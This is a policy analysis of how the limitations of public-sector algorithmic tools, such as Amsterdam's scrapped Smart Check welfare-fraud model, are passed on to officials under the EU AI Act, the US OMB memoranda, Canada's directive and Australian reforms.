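In Amsterdam, the city acted on its algorithm's limitations instead of leaving them to individual caseworkers. In 2021 it began testing whether AI could detect welfare fraud fairly. It trained a model called Smart Check on past welfare applications. The model used 15 facts about each application to pick out those that needed further investigation.

The first version of the model unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's commentary *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city revised it, partly by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily so that the model's mistakes are spread more evenly across groups.

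The City of Amsterdam then described Smart Check in the algorithm register as an improvement on existing practice. It wrote that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age and nationality, and was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation. As in many Dutch register entries, the "considerations" field listed advantages first. But the city also promised to decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

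The pilot used real welfare applications, and its results contradicted the register entry. The city found that the system was neither fair nor effective, according to MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The Digital Speaker reports that the model now also unfairly targeted Dutch nationals. If so, the correction had partly moved the unfairness from one group to another. Weights that balance a model's mistakes among past applicants may not balance them among new ones, and the city could find this out only by trying the model on new applications.

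Unlike Toeslagen, Amsterdam examined its model's selections before and during a pilot, when stopping was still fairly easy. It also gave the journalists several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed applicants, so outsiders could examine the result.

Abandoning Smart Check did not make the city's welfare checks fair. Staff still had to decide whom to investigate, and the city's own analysis before the pilot had found that its existing way of selecting applications treated most groups less equally than the model did.

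## What the law requires suppliers and agencies to pass on

Amsterdam tested and dropped Smart Check largely by choice. The European Union's AI Act will require some such precautions from December 2027, although public bodies that already use a system will mostly have until August 2030.

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, predicting reoffending and identifying people by their faces. The provider is the body that develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it. An agency that builds its own tool, as Toeslagen did, is both provider and deployer.

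### The AI Act, stage by stage

In the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people's safety or rights at risk. "When appropriate", they must also state how well it performs for particular groups. The vendor of the hypothetical home-care tool would probably have to tell the city that it had tested the tool only on people over 65. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", a standard that many answers on vendors' voluntary FactSheets did not meet.

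*Article 14* requires the provider to design a system so that the people overseeing its use can understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. An inspector can check whether a training course mentioned automation bias, but not whether a caseworker keeps it in mind at work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, questions how anyone could enforce such awareness, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

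Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger people's safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. Such a rule would have made it harder for the Dutch probation service to justify using OxRec for seven months after the Inspectorate reported its first findings.

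*Article 27* requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Since the 2026 amendments, they may refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work but can carry an omission from one document into the next. The probation service's data protection assessment, for example, did not mention its algorithms.

Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and may not use a system that isn't listed there. Providers have to upload their instructions for use, which would give the public more information than most entries in the Dutch register do. However, systems used in law enforcement or migration are exempt from this upload requirement, so a lawyer could look up the limitations of a tool used in refusing someone home care, but not of one used against a suspect.

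| Stage | What the AI Act requires | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | Instructions that state accuracy, limitations and risks | Provider |
| Received by the agency | The instructions must accompany the system | Provider |
| Built into software and procedures | A design that people can oversee; use according to the instructions | Provider and deployer |
| Shown to the deciding official | No explicit duty; overseers must be able to understand the limitations | Provider |
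| Acted on | Overseers must have the means and authority to override the output | Provider and deployer |

The overseer can be someone other than the deciding official. A city could assign oversight to a manager who reads the instructions and checks monthly statistics, while the caseworkers see only a score. Whether the caseworkers also see a warning depends largely on how the vendor words the instructions. If the vendor writes that the software must mark every applicant under 65, the city has to follow that instruction. If the vendor writes only that it tested the software on people over 65, the city has the information but no clear instruction to show it to anyone.

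Another provision, on "AI literacy", covers everyone who operates or uses an AI system for an organisation, so it was the duty most likely to reach every caseworker. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that these people knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, organisations need only "take measures to support" that knowledge and do not have to guarantee any particular level.

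The Act requires two people to verify a facial recognition match separately, unless national or EU law exempts the police. Two officers who compare the same pictures would satisfy this rule without adding independent evidence. The Act also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. Detroit's settlement is stricter because it also bans arrests based on a match followed directly by a lineup.

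### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. The postponed duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

A system already in use on that date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The extra time also covers new copies of an existing product. If a company first sells a risk tool in Europe in 2027 and a city buys it unchanged in 2029, the company does not have to supply the instructions required by Article 13 until August 2030.

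The amendments do not list the registration article among the postponed provisions. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so an authority probably does not have to register one before then.

European lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards detailing how companies can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

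The amendments also strengthened one duty to pass on limitations. If a company or agency turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody should make this change. A developer could therefore avoid disclosing known failures by writing one sentence that rules out high-risk uses.

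Providers and deployers that break these rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Chapter XII of the Act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to public authorities, so an agency that ignores a vendor's instructions might be fined in one country but not in another.

### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

These duties apply only if the tool is an AI system, which the Act defines as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition would cover the Dutch benefits model, which learned its weights from past claims. Robodebt would almost certainly fall outside it, because officials chose the rule of dividing by 26 and the software only applied it.

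OxRec is harder to classify. Its developers derived the weights from data on Swedish prisoners, which looks like inference, but the finished formula is arithmetic that an officer could do on a calculator. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established statistical methods, including certain uses of regression, which many risk scores are based on. Lawyers can argue about whether that exclusion covers OxRec. An agency that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to argue that it does, although a wrong score does the same harm whichever method produced it.

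American and Canadian rules are clearer about which systems they cover. The American federal government's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, but it doesn't exclude any system for being too simple. OxRec would probably meet that definition, but Robodebt would not. Canada's rules cover any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so they would also cover a scheme like Robodebt.

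The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, and vendors of AI transcription tools could argue that drafting a case note is no more than that.

### The American memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how US federal agencies are run, released two memoranda on AI in April 2025 (DLA Piper, *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government*, 2025). The memoranda apply only to federal agencies, so they would not have helped a Wisconsin judge or a Detroit detective.

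*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding on benefits, identifying suspects and assessing the risk of reoffending.

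Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the agency must find another way to test the system, such as querying it and checking its answers. The agency must also regularly train operators to interpret the system's output, and the training should be specific to that system.

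This training duty applies more directly to the deciding official than the AI Act's oversight rules do, because a caseworker who uses a score would normally count as an operator. But Vought only encouraged agencies, "where practicable", to document the known limitations of the AI they buy. A trainer could therefore meet the duty without a list of the product's known limitations.

The other memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Agencies must tell bidders if they expect to use a product for high-impact purposes, and must write contracts that let them do the testing and monitoring M-25-21 requires. Any limitation that emerges goes to the agency, but M-25-22 does not require anyone to show it to the official using the product.

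Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, including the labour and veterans' departments, but a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified some of their uses of AI, which can be legitimate because a tool that plays a minor part in a decision is not high-impact. But officials may underestimate a tool's influence, and an agency that calls a score "just one factor" avoids the training requirement and all the others for high-impact AI.

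An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously hinder critical operations, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. Agencies face no fine for breaking the rules, and no outside regulator enforces them. Vought stated that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue over an untrained caseworker. The OMB does not appear to have withdrawn either memorandum.

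### Canada, model contracts and Australia

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about a system's risks before they use the system and to publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. Departments must also train employees to review and explain the system's decisions. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that issued the directive, can take administrative measures against a department that breaks it, but the directive does not provide for fines. Departments have published few assessments, which suggests that the prospect of these measures has done little to make them comply.

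European agencies that do not want to wait until 2027 can demand information by contract. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the supplier must provide instructions for use much like those in Article 13, allow audits and help the agency explain individual decisions. The clauses are voluntary and bind a supplier only if the agency puts them in the contract. If the supplier then does not disclose a limitation, the agency can use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, but a caseworker or claimant who needed the information generally cannot.

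In Australia, the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation and let independent experts examine the rules behind it. The government accepted the idea and began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but it is unclear how far that work has progressed.

Narrower reforms have made more progress. The tribunal that replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024 must publish decisions with significant implications for law or policy. Had this rule applied earlier, the early rulings against averaging should have become public. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. This requirement would cover a simple calculation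 like averaging, but an agency could comply without disclosing that the calculation was often wrong.

| Rules | Who must receive the limitation | Is the deciding official named? | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer; overseers must be able to understand it | Only if assigned to oversight | Fines, but each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| US memoranda | The agency; operators receive training | As an operator, but with no right to a list of limitations | The agency must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver |
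| Canada's directive | The department and the public; employees receive training | As an employee who needs training | Administrative measures |
| EU model clauses | The agency that buys the system | No | Contract remedies |
| Australia's privacy law | Nobody; the public learns only that a program is used | No | Action by the privacy regulator |

None of these rules explicitly requires a warning next to the score when the official makes the decision. Wisconsin's written advisement comes closer, because it is in the report the judge reads before sentencing.

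### The cost of more paperwork

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and achieved only a delay. Lawmakers conceded in the amending regulation that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. A small town that buys one risk tool may have to assess its effect on privacy and fundamental rights, register it, keep its logs for at least six months and appoint trained overseers. The town could do all this without any caseworker learning what the tool gets wrong.

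There is some evidence that organisations treat such duties as a formality. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. The empty fields in the Dutch register are further evidence of this.

Supporters of the rules can reply that one supplier's test serves every town that buys the product, so the cost per town may be small. The amendments also let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and provide for a questionnaire to help public bodies with the rights assessment. But a new company with three customers still has to pay for the same test out of much lower sales.

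The objection about burden applies most to documents that stay in the purchasing file, and much less to a duty to show the limitation on the caseworker's screen. Once the vendor has written that nobody has tested the tool on people under 65, displaying that sentence beside a younger applicant's score is a minor change to the software. The caseworker would also not have to look for it in the manual. Lawmakers who worry about the burden could shorten the assessments and add this duty.

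A badly designed duty could fill screens with so many warnings that officials learn to click them away. To avoid this, the software could show only limitations that apply to the current case, such as one related to the applicant's age. The evidence for specific warnings is promising but comes from outside public agencies, so a trial should come before a general rule. The AI Act already requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 13, 14 and 26. These could recommend that providers state in their instructions which limitations the deciding official must see, and deployers would then have to follow those instructions.
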